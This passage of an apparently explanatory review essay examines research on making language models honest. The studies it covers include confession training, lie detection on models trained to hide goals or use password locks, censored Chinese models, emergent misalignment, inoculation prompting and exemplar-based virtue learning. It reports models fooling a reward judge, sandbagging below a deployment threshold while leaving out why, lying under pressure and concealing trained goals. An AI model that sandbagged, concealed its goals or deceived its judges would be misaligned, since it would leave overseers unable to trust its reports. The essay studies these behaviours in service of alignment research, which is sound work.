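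During training, this weak judge became worse at recognising answers that broke the rules, as the model learned to fool it. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet the model came to confess nearly all of its failures. This supports the claim that confessing was the easier way to earn the reward. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison run in which the model learned the same tricks without the confession reward, because practising a trick may also make a model better at recognising it.

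The argument is weakest for faults that the judge can't recognise even when it looks for them. If a model adds a subtle security flaw to a program and reports that the code is safe, the judge may accept the denial almost every time. Then $d$ is close to 1, and honesty has almost no advantage. Developers most want a confession in these cases, because they have little other chance of finding the flaw.

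### What the confessions revealed and missed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations it failed to confess is higher, because the total includes responses where it behaved well. If it misbehaved half the time, for example, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

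*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research paper, gives more detail. In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed to at least half of its violations. Five of them measured hallucinations, with these combined results:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The figures add up to only 95.3%, so rates calculated from them are approximate. The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to a hallucination in about 21% of the responses that had none. About 78% of the responses that drew a confession did contain a hallucination.

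Models can make false confessions even without confession training. Cooney and colleagues asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four of these traits in 17.5 to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. A test that counts only correct admissions would give a high score to a model that confesses to everything.

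According to OpenAI, almost all of the violations that confessions missed were missed because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. Confessions can't replace fact-checking, because a model can honestly deny a mistake it hasn't noticed. They probably work worst on errors that models make consistently and state with high confidence.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from a newer version before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, its confessions became more likely to state plainly that it had failed to meet an objective. Before training, they had more often expressed uncertainty.

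The exception was a test for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The prompt said that OpenAI would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. After training, the model seemed to confess less often. The researchers read the responses and found that it usually admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. They call these cases borderline, but a developer who reads such a confession learns only that the answers were wrong and misses the more important fact that the model chose to fail. If the model left out the reason deliberately, its confession was misleading even though it was true.

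The fixed format may hide other problems, because a model can answer honestly about the objectives on its list without mentioning something that nobody thought to ask about. Developers can also look for misbehaviour in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In Barak and colleagues' early comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though adding confessions helped in some tests. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which confessions were not meant to cover. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no reasoning, so they may remain useful if chains of thought become harder to read.

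OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept that used relatively little training data. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues hoped to add it to all of the company's reinforcement learning, which is possible because the judge needs no answer key.

Even with separate rewards, the confession and the answer are still connected because both come from the same parameters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporter as an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model writes its main answer, so training it can't make those answers worse, but it also can't make them more honest.

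### Honesty training on models that lie

OpenAI and Li and colleagues each tested one main method on one model. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared many methods at Anthropic on five kinds of dishonest behaviour. In each case, they needed evidence that the model knew the truth:

| Test | What the model misreports | Evidence that it knows the truth |
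|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | The answer to a multiple-choice question, if the user implies a harmful purpose | It answers correctly when the question is neutral |
| Password lock | The answer to a mathematics problem, unless the prompt contains a password | It answers correctly with the password |
| Secret instruction | An encrypted instruction in the prompt | It follows the instruction |
| Hidden goal | Its trained habit of exploiting flaws in reward models | It sometimes reveals the habit when researchers write the start of its reply |
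| MASK | A fact that its assigned role gives it a reason to deny | It answers correctly without the pressure |

The first and last tests used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released. The others used models that Anthropic had trained to hide something. The researchers didn't allow any method to use examples from the tests, because in practice developers most need honesty about things they can't check.

The best training method used dialogues in which a system prompt encourages deception but the assistant responds honestly. In one, the prompt tells a car-repair assistant to play down serious faults, and the assistant discloses this instruction when the user asks whether it has deceptive goals. In a second kind of dialogue, the assistant tells someone with grinding brakes to keep driving, then admits that this was dishonest and dangerous. These admissions resemble the ones Li and colleagues used. Claude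 Sonnet 3.7 wrote all the data, with an added instruction to be honest when it wrote the honest replies.

| Method | Average honesty rate |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on honest responses | 52% |
| The same, with a prompt that asks for honesty | 65% |

Further training of any kind might disrupt a habit of lying that earlier training had added. To check this, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on computer code, web text and ordinary instructions. Honesty training worked clearly better than these, so most of its effect probably came from the content of the examples. The training data had nothing to do with the test questions, so the models can't have learned the answers from it.

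Results varied widely between the tests behind these averages. The best combination reached about 80% honesty or more on the harm-pressure, secret-instruction and MASK tests. The password-locked model recovered 58% of its unlocked performance. On the hidden-goal test, fine-tuning reached only 36% honesty, compared with 10% for prompting alone. The starting average of 27% also depends on test design, since the researchers chose only harm-pressure questions that Claude answered wrongly under pressure.

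It is also doubtful that every false answer was a lie. Anthropic trained the password-locked model to imitate a weaker model when the password was absent, so it may sometimes have been confused rather than withholding an answer. Wang and colleagues report that when they used the same model to generate the user's next message, this simulated user called 77% of the incorrect solutions wrong. But it also called 40% of the correct ones wrong, so this is fairly weak evidence that the model knew which solutions were wrong.

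The researchers also tried to create a separate honest mode that a marker in the prompt would switch on. It did no better than ordinary honesty training, and the two modes affected each other. The model still sometimes lied in honest mode, and training that mode also made its ordinary answers more honest. An adapter prevents this change to ordinary answers, but it may not stop the model from lying in honest mode.

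Auditors can get almost as much from repeated questioning as from training. When Wang and colleagues used a good prompt and asked the model with the hidden goal four times, it was about as likely to give at least one honest answer as it was to answer honestly in one attempt with their best method. The auditor would still need a way to tell which answers were honest.

### Censored models and ordinary chat data

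It may be easier to get the truth from models that researchers have trained to lie than from models that became dishonest in other ways. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, therefore used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often make false claims or refuse to answer when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly. Casademunt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have the knowledge and suppress it.

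Researchers selected 90 questions about censored topics that often produced false answers. They compiled over 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these topics. They then asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if more responses stated it than contradicted it. The model revealed 26% of the facts before fine-tuning on general honesty data and 73% after. That data contained nothing about censored topics, so the model must have learned these facts before fine-tuning.

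The training dialogues came from *Split Personality Training*. In each, the user asks whether the assistant's previous response was fully honest and unbiased, and the assistant answers accurately. The researchers chose this set from several because it did best on ten other questions. Training on it also helped the larger Qwen3-32B, but much less, and no method they tested removed all the false responses.

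Training on Alpaca's ordinary instruction data also made the models' answers more truthful, although less than the honesty data did. Casademunt and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Any further training might weaken the censorship, learning to follow instructions might itself encourage honesty, or the Alpaca answers might reflect different political values because a Western model wrote them.

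To test whether it mattered who wrote the answers, the researchers replaced the Alpaca answers with answers to the same questions from DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model. According to the main text, training on these answers lowered honesty scores, while according to the appendix, the result was similar to no training. Either way, the improvement disappeared. If further training or practice with instructions were enough, DeepSeek's answers should have helped too, so the improvement probably depended partly on the original answers themselves.

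This doesn't explain the larger gains from honesty data. Casademunt and colleagues had the Qwen models rewrite the honesty dialogues that Claude had written for Anthropic's study, and the new versions generally worked better than Claude's. A censored model could therefore learn to reveal more from honest replies it had written itself.

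## How dishonest examples in one area affect honesty elsewhere

Li and colleagues used false quiz answers to teach GPT-4.1 to confess, and those examples seem to have also made it less honest about quiz answers. A more serious worry is that dishonest examples on one subject could make a model dishonest on subjects the examples never mention.

### Insecure code and lies under pressure

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026), the rate of such answers on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about 20%.

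Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The second result suggests that the insecure code mattered less than what it implied about the assistant writing it.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether honesty suffers in the same way. They trained three open models on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers about programming, mathematics or medicine, using roughly 5,000 to 10,000 examples each time. They then used three parts of MASK to test whether the models lied under pressure. In one case, a model told customers a product was healthy although it believed the product might contain harmful substances.

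These are the honesty scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where higher is better:

| Training data | Stating facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 44.1 | 50.0 |
| Secure code | 43.1 | 44.8 | 12.5 |
| Severely insecure code | 53.3 | 48.0 | 6.3 |
| Correct mathematics | 62.8 | 47.2 | 9.4 |
| Severely wrong mathematics | 36.5 | 46.4 | 2.1 |
| Correct medical answers | 74.5 | 85.6 | 14.6 |
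| Severely wrong medical answers | 32.5 | 98.4 | 9.4 |

Training on wrong mathematics answers lowered the score for stating facts by 26 points compared with training on correct ones, and training on wrong medical answers lowered it by 42. But training on insecure code raised the score by 10 points compared with training on secure code, and training on wrong medical answers made the model almost perfectly honest on the disinformation test. The statistics score fell by at least 35 points even after training on correct answers, so fine-tuning of any kind caused most of that loss.

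Training on wrong answers about finance and law gave the most consistent results. All three models scored between 9.5 and 18.3 for stating facts after training on severely wrong answers, compared with 39.1 to 65.7 after training on correct ones. However, these scores may partly measure truthfulness rather than honesty, because Hu and colleagues say that they compared statements under pressure with the model's neutral answer "or the ground truth".

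### The claim about 1% of bad examples

Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into 10,000 ordinary instruction examples from Alpaca. With 1% wrong answers (about 100), Qwen2.5-7B's score for stating facts on MASK fell by 25% of its original value, from about 59 to about 44. The study's best-known claim, which DeTure repeats, is that 1% of bad training samples is enough to reduce honest behaviour by over 20%. The claim appears in the abstract, but it is based on only this model and one part of MASK. The caption of the paper's overview figure gives the necessary share as 5%.

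The full results for Llama 3.1 8B show a less dramatic effect:

| Share of wrong medical answers | Stating facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| 0% (Alpaca only) | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| 1% | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
| 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

With 1% wrong answers in its training data, Llama was slightly more honest about facts than before fine-tuning, but 12 points less honest than after training on Alpaca alone. It also lost 14 points on disinformation and none on statistics. A small share of bad examples therefore probably does some harm, but the headline figure shouldn't be read as a general rule.

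A second benchmark, DeceptionBench, gives weaker support. It measures how often a model's final answer contradicts the reasoning it has just written. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% after training on Alpaca alone, 21.1% when wrong medical answers made up 5% of the training data, and 30.6% when they made up 30%. Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% to 22.8% with 2% wrong answers, but the benchmark has only 180 questions, so the increase amounts to about seven responses.

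Hu and colleagues also simulated an assistant that learns from its users. Llama played a therapist, another model played the users, and the researchers trained Llama on the conversations that these users rated highest. Some users were biased, for example wanting support for a return to heavy drinking. When 10% of users were biased, the deception rate rose from 27.9% to 30.5%, a difference of about five questions that could easily be chance. When all users were biased, the rate reached 36.5%.

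### The persona account

The most popular explanation for such transfer starts with pretraining, where the text comes from many kinds of sources, including careful reference works, conspiracy websites and villains in novels. To predict how a passage continues, a model has to infer what kind of speaker produced it. If developers then fine-tune the model on wrong answers, it can learn each one separately, or it can infer that the assistant is a careless or dishonest speaker. The second inference affects answers on every subject, because the same assistant gives them all.

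Suppose there are only two kinds of speaker. A reliable one makes false statements 2% of the time and a careless one 40% of the time, and the model starts out 95% sure that it is writing as the reliable one. After one false statement, Bayes' rule gives the odds

$$\frac{P(\text{careless} \mid \text{false})}{P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{false})} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times \frac{0.40}{0.02} \approx 1.05 .$$

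| False statements seen | Probability of the careless speaker | Chance that the next answer is false, on any subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 51% | 21% |
| 2 | 95% | 38% |

Each true statement moves the odds back by a factor of $0.98/0.60 \approx 1.6$, so about six true statements cancel one false one. The example shows how a few answers could have a wide effect, although fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule.

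With these numbers, a data set favours the careless speaker only if more than about 14% of it is false, so the 1% result needs further explanation. If 100 bad medical answers among 10,000 good examples do make a model less honest, either they must be answers that a reliable speaker would almost never give, or the model must infer different speakers for different kinds of prompt.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of this account in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Alpaca, a small chat model, on true or false answers to most of the questions in TruthfulQA, then tested it on the rest, which covered unrelated misconceptions. They also used a separate set of 83 misconceptions.

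| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA | Truthful answers, separate set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 54% |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 74% | 59% |
| False answers to TruthfulQA | 10% | 31% |
| Correct answers to ordinary trivia | 24% | 45% |

The false answers clearly made the model less truthful on both sets. The evidence that truthfulness generalizes is weaker, since the gain on the separate set was well within the margin of error. Some of the gain on TruthfulQA may also come from learning to say "no", which is often the correct answer because many of its questions contain a false assumption.

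In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on equations, each labelled with the name of an invented speaker. Every arithmetic symbol had a correct and an incorrect meaning. When some speakers were right about nearly everything and others wrong about nearly everything, the models predicted that a reliable speaker would be right even about a symbol that speaker had not used in training. They did not do this when each speaker was right about different symbols.

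Probes could recover both the correct and the incorrect answer from these models' activations, whichever speaker the equation named. This suggests that the models computed both answers and then gave the one that matched the speaker. If large models do the same, false examples may change which answer a model gives while it still computes the correct one, and its false statements would then be dishonest. However, real text seldom labels its speakers so clearly.

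### A habit of wrong answers

A simpler explanation is that the model just learns to answer wrongly. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of this in *Knowingly Wrong*. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In mathematics, the levels ran from mostly correct solutions to nonsense, and the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose across them from 4% to over 60%. The model's general knowledge hardly changed. In all four areas, misalignment increased with how strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers.

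The researchers then took 12 facts from recent news that the model already believed and replaced each with a false version. They used these false versions to produce two data sets. For the first, they told a model to assert each false claim and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so both data sets contained only answers.

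Training on a coherent story caused less misalignment than training on bare assertions for 11 of the 12 facts, even though both made the model assert the false claim. If the misalignment came only from a habit of giving wrong answers, both kinds of training should have caused the same amount. Among models trained on the bare assertions, misalignment was higher the more strongly a probe still ranked the true version above the false one (a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another).

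Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to the conflict between what the model asserts and what it still believes. The persona account can also explain the result, because someone who asserts what they know to be false is lying, while someone who lives in a world where the claim is true is being honest. Another possible explanation is the wording of the data. The bare assertions came from a model instructed to conceal something, so they might contain traces of evasion, and a simple word-counting classifier could tell the two data sets apart.

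The evidence is also mixed on whether the model believes the wrong answers it gives. After training on the answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, it stated wrong answers in its own words but still gave the right option more probability in multiple-choice questions. However, a probe was less able to distinguish its trained answers from true ones. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) suggests caution with such probes. In five models, fine-tuning left a strong trace in the activations whatever the data contained. A direction that separated "honest" from "dishonest" versions almost perfectly did little better than chance on reworded questions.

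### Lost knowledge and weakened safety training

Bad training data might also damage a model's knowledge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that wrong answers may reflect this damage rather than a change in disposition. Lost knowledge probably isn't the main cause in Hu and colleagues' mixtures, where scores for knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed about the same.

Another possibility is that any unusual fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training. *Position* (2026) reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after training on harmless aesthetic preferences, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that trained on insecure code. This is an important baseline, but it does not show which of the rival explanations is correct.

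*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on unpopular preferences, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, produced emergent misalignment, but training on popular ones didn't. Fine-tuning alone is therefore not enough to cause it. The persona account fits these results better, if the model associates odd tastes with an odd or hostile speaker.

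Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They looked for patterns in the activations of four open models that became stronger after training on bad data. These patterns corresponded to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, among other things. Strengthening a single pattern made as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and adjusting patterns in misaligned models brought them close to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

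A single "bad persona" is probably too simple an explanation, because different bad examples may lead a model to infer different speakers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a pattern found in a copy trained on insecure code. This increased misalignment, while removing the pattern found in the medical model itself reduced it.

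### Asking for the bad behaviour

If the persona account is right, bad examples should do less harm when the prompt includes an instruction to produce them. Suppose we add "Give a false answer" to the prompt in the two-speaker example, and both speakers comply 95% of the time. The ratio of their probabilities of giving a false answer is then 1, so a false answer is no evidence of carelessness.

In inoculation prompting, developers add a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and leave it out when people use the model. For example, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

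Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three data sets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code, almost eliminated the broad misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A prompt describing the code's hidden errors also worked, but a similarly worded prompt stating only that users often ask for code did not. This is good evidence that the meaning of the request matters, which it would not if the models were simply learning a habit of copying bad answers.

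Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that prompts work better if they bring out more of the bad behaviour before training. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts meant to prevent emergent misalignment often failed to bring it out at all, possibly because the untrained model refused.

Inoculation also leaves some of the problem in place. Tan and colleagues could still produce broad misalignment in the inoculated models with prompts such as "You write insecure code". Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness with three data sets, one of which consisted of obvious lies in answer to trivia questions. Their models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when given the inoculation prompt again, and sometimes even when given a prompt with a similar form but the opposite meaning. Using training answers that came from the model itself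 or included reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Pretraining text about AI systems

Fine-tuning examples provide evidence about the speaker, but the model's starting assumption about them comes from pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about AI systems affect that assumption. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios on topics such as deception, flattery and avoiding shutdown, each with one good and one bad option.

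| Pretraining text | Bad option chosen, scenarios with related training documents | Bad option chosen, scenarios without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A random choice would be bad 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% is little evidence that the models learned to misbehave. The fall to 9% is much more convincing, especially since it also occurred in scenarios the researchers had written no documents about. When both models were given the same further training and a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on the positive text still chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the positive text only at the end of pretraining worked nearly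 as well as adding it throughout.

These scenarios measure more than honesty, and choosing an option is easier than being honest in a long conversation. The models were small, and the researchers trained each version only once. The positive text also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. The two-speaker example suggests a possible reason. If the model initially gives the reliable speaker a probability of 99.9% instead of 95%, it takes three false statements instead of one to make the careless speaker more likely.

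### Mixing in honest data

Bad examples usually make up a small part of a training set. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by mixing insecure code with helpful and honest chat responses. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and at most about 2% of GPT-4.1's answers to standard questions were misaligned.

The good results depended on the form of the question. When a prompt asked the models to write their answers inside a short code template, 25% of GPT-4o's answers and 43% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Even when only 20% of the training set was insecure code, the rates were 22% and 31%. Researchers call this conditional misalignment, and it fits the idea that a model infers different speakers for different kinds of prompt.

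Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, some of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the training set, the model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, and its truthfulness on TruthfulQA did not fall. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and honest responses. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled the code data. A developer therefore needs to test a repaired model with prompts similar to the suspect data, which is difficult if nobody knows which data were bad.

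Other researchers had reported that a few good examples could reverse the damage almost at once. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found the same, but traced most of the effect to a difference in length between the good and bad responses. After removing that difference, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then well behaved again. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* likewise found that changing only the format of the bad examples greatly reduced the misalignment they caused.

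## Learning honesty from exemplars of good character

According to an old philosophical account, people become honest by watching others they admire and then practising. Developers also train models on examples of good conduct, but a model that copies an honest biographer's answers can end up stating invented birthdays as facts. The philosophical account helps to explain what such a model has failed to learn.

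### Honest acts and honest people

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that people are born with the capacity for virtue but acquire the virtues themselves by practice, as builders learn by building. A child becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first because her parents insist on it.

This raises a puzzle, because it seems someone would already have to be honest to do honest things. Aristotle replies with a comparison to grammar. A person can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or at someone else's prompting, without knowing any grammar. Similarly, a person can do what a virtuous person would do without doing it the way a virtuous person would. To act in that way, Aristotle says, she must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character.

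Both of his exceptions apply to language models. A model that guesses a birthday correctly has told the truth by chance, and one that repeats a memorised demonstration has told it at someone else's suggestion. To a reader, either model's answer looks the same as one from a person who knows the date and wants to report it faithfully.

Aristotle also describes truthfulness as a mean between boasting, which is claiming more merit than one has, and false modesty, which is claiming less. The description also fits claims to knowledge. A model overclaims when it states guesses as facts, and underclaims when it answers "I don't know" about things it has learned.

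### Pointing at good people

Aristotle's account leaves learners with the problem of recognising virtue before they have it. In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, Zagzebski (2010) proposes that they can recognise it without a definition. She borrows the idea from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that words such as "water" and "gold" refer to whatever is the same kind of stuff as certain samples. People talked about water successfully for thousands of years before anyone knew it was H₂O, even when they had wrong ideas about it, because they could point to samples. Chemists later found out what the samples had in common.

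Zagzebski suggests that "good person" works in the same way. Good people are people like *that*, where "that" picks out an exemplar such as Confucius or Francis of Assisi. We identify exemplars through admiration, and then find out what makes them good by observing them, telling stories about them and doing psychological research. She defines the other moral terms by reference to these people:

- A virtue is a trait that we admire in an admirable person.
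- A right act in certain circumstances is what the admirable person would take to be most favoured by the balance of reasons in those circumstances.
- A duty is an act that the admirable person would feel guilty for not doing.

On this view, people can learn honesty before they settle what it is. People disagree, for example, about whether an honest doctor must volunteer bad news that a patient hasn't asked for. An exemplarist would study doctors who are widely admired for their honesty to see what they do and why. The results might show that the usual definition of honesty is wrong, just as chemists showed that water is not an element.

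### Objections from moral education

Teachers have used exemplars for centuries, and philosophers of education have long argued about the risks. An obvious one is that people admire the wrong exemplars. Zagzebski replies that admiration is generally trustworthy if it survives reflection and criticism by others, though it comes with no guarantee, just like eyesight and memory. She concedes that a whole community could be so wrong about its exemplars that even its concept of goodness is mistaken.

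That reply is weaker for honesty than for most virtues. Anyone can see a firefighter enter a burning building, but honesty depends on whether someone's words match her beliefs, which onlookers can't see. A successful swindler is, by definition, someone people think is honest. The best evidence is probably indirect, such as a person's willingness to admit mistakes when doing so harms her interests.

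A second risk is that learners copy only an exemplar's outward behaviour. A pupil who admires a blunt teacher may become rude instead of honest. Han responds to this risk in *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education?* by drawing on a common distinction between imitation, which is copying the exemplar's behaviour, and emulation, in which the learner works out why the exemplar behaves that way and develops her own way of acting on those reasons in other situations. Han also cites the philosopher Henderson, who argues that pupils who lack practical wisdom can develop it by emulating a teacher who has it.

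Exemplars can also discourage people or make them envious. Han cites philosophers who think some envy is useful because it moves people to close the gap between themselves and the person they envy. Even villains can show learners what they don't want to become. Han recommends that pupils discuss and reflect on exemplars instead of simply accepting them, which would also help with the problem of choosing the wrong ones.

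Zagzebski also acknowledges that no exemplar is exactly like the learner, and perhaps none has ever been in the learner's circumstances, so what is right for the exemplar may not be right for the learner. This is a minor qualification for humans but the main problem for language models.

### A logical version with two different rules

Researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute have turned Zagzebski's theory into formal logic. The later of their two versions, which Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) describe in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, has four steps:

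1. A learner admires another agent's action if the learner is pleased and believes that the action has positive utility, meaning that it does more good than harm.
2. If the learner admires an agent's actions $n$ times, that agent becomes an exemplar.
3. The learner looks for a type of action that the exemplar performs in at least $m$ situations and generalises over them. If the exemplar is honest when talking with Jack and when talking with Jill, the generalisation is that she is honest when talking with anyone.
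4. The learner adopts this trait and performs the same type of action whenever the general situation arises.

The method needs only a few observations, unlike the statistical training of a language model. But in the example with Jack and Jill, the observations are already labeled "honesty", so the learner doesn't have to work out which of the exemplar's actions were honest.

To calculate the utility of an event $e$ at time $t$, the researchers add up the value $\mu$ of every state that it starts and subtract the value of every state that it ends, up to some horizon $H$:

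$$\nu(e,t)=\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\left(\sum_{f\in \text{started}}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in \text{ended}}\mu(f,y)\right).$$

This changes Zagzebski's theory considerably, because she wanted people to pick out exemplars without a description of goodness, and here the utility function supplies one. Suppose the function counts only customer satisfaction, and a flattering lie gives a customer 3 points at each of two moments. The lie then has a utility of 6, so a learner who is pleased by it will admire the liar. The researchers say that the nature and source of the utility function remain open questions.

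They tested the method on a market where sellers describe their goods. In their earlier version, *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), an honest seller calls a broken item broken and an unbroken item unbroken. From these two observations, the learner acquires the rule

$$\langle\, \text{holds}(x,t),\ \text{happens}(\text{utter}(x),t)\,\rangle,$$

which means "if $x$ is true, say $x$". In the later version, the seller truthfully describes one new item and one old one. The learner, $d$, also has beliefs about the seller's state of mind, and the researchers specify that it considers the seller an exemplar. This time it acquires the rule

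$$\langle\, \mathbf{B}(d,t,\ \text{holds}(x,t)\wedge \nu(\text{utter}(x),t)>0),\ \text{utter}(x)\,\rangle,$$

which means "if you believe that $x$ is true and that saying it does more good than harm, say $x$". When asked about another item, the learner described it accurately.

The earlier rule concerns truthfulness, while the later one is closer to honesty. The observed sales can't tell them apart, because the seller always knew the condition of the goods. They differ only when a seller is mistaken or ignorant. Suppose the goods are phones, and saying what is true always does more good than harm:

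| Phone | What the seller believes | "If it is true, say it" | "If you believe it, say it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | It is new | "New" | "New" |
| Used | It is new | "Used" | "New" |
| Used, in a sealed box | Nothing either way | "Used" | No statement required |

A seller who doesn't know what is in a sealed box can follow the truth rule only by luck. If he has to describe the contents, he has to guess, much as a model guesses a person's birthday when its training rewards only the correct date. The belief rule doesn't require him to say anything he doesn't believe.

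Even the belief rule differs from honesty. Honesty requires a seller to believe whatever he states, $\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$. The learned rule requires him to state what he believes when it is useful, but doesn't forbid him to add a lie. If he thinks the truth would do more harm than good, the rule allows him to say anything. This made no difference in the simulation, because the learner only answered a question about an item's condition and had no reason to lie.

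### Inferring what an exemplar cares about

Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, suggest a statistical method instead. They think Aristotle suits machine learning better than other moral philosophers because he says practical wisdom comes from experience with particular cases rather than from general rules. In their proposal, a machine first observes how morally excellent people act and infers the reward function, or set of goals, that best explains their choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The machine then trains itself on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

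Trying to learn what an exemplar is aiming at could avoid some of the trouble with copying her, because the machine can pursue the same aim in a different situation. But it can learn that she aims at honesty only from cases where honesty and other aims lead to different behaviour.

Suppose a machine is judging whether the biographer wants to match her words to her knowledge or always wants to give an answer. Both explanations predict that she will state a birthday she knows, so those answers don't favour either one. When she doesn't know, suppose the probability that she says "I don't know" is 95% under the honest explanation and 5% under the other. Each admission of ignorance then multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by 19. If she states the 95 birthdays she knows out of 100 and admits ignorance on the other five, the five admissions multiply the odds by $19^5$, or about 2.5 million,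 while the 95 answers leave them unchanged.

A few good examples could therefore be enough, but only if the machine can detect when she knows the answer. If it can't, the same data also fit a third explanation, that she likes to say "I don't know" about 5% of the time.

Berberich and Diepold mention Plutarch's writings, the Bible and reports about Muhammad as possible sources of exemplary behaviour, and suggest that each culture could choose its own exemplars democratically. But they think these sources contain too few cases for robust imitation, and that many of the situations are too unlike modern ones. They propose a modern "Plutarch", a crowd-sourced collection of how people act in a set of test situations.

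They admit that such a collection would be only as good as the people in it, though they expect participants who know that someone is recording them to behave better than usual. The recorded answers might therefore be more honest, but they would not show how people speak when nobody can check, which is when honesty matters most. The collection would also need to include what each participant knew, which researchers could control by giving people different amounts of information before asking them the same question.

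Berberich and Diepold also acknowledge that a machine trained this way, especially a neural network, would have difficulty giving reasons for its actions. It could cite only the experiences that shaped it.

### Whether neural networks vindicate exemplars

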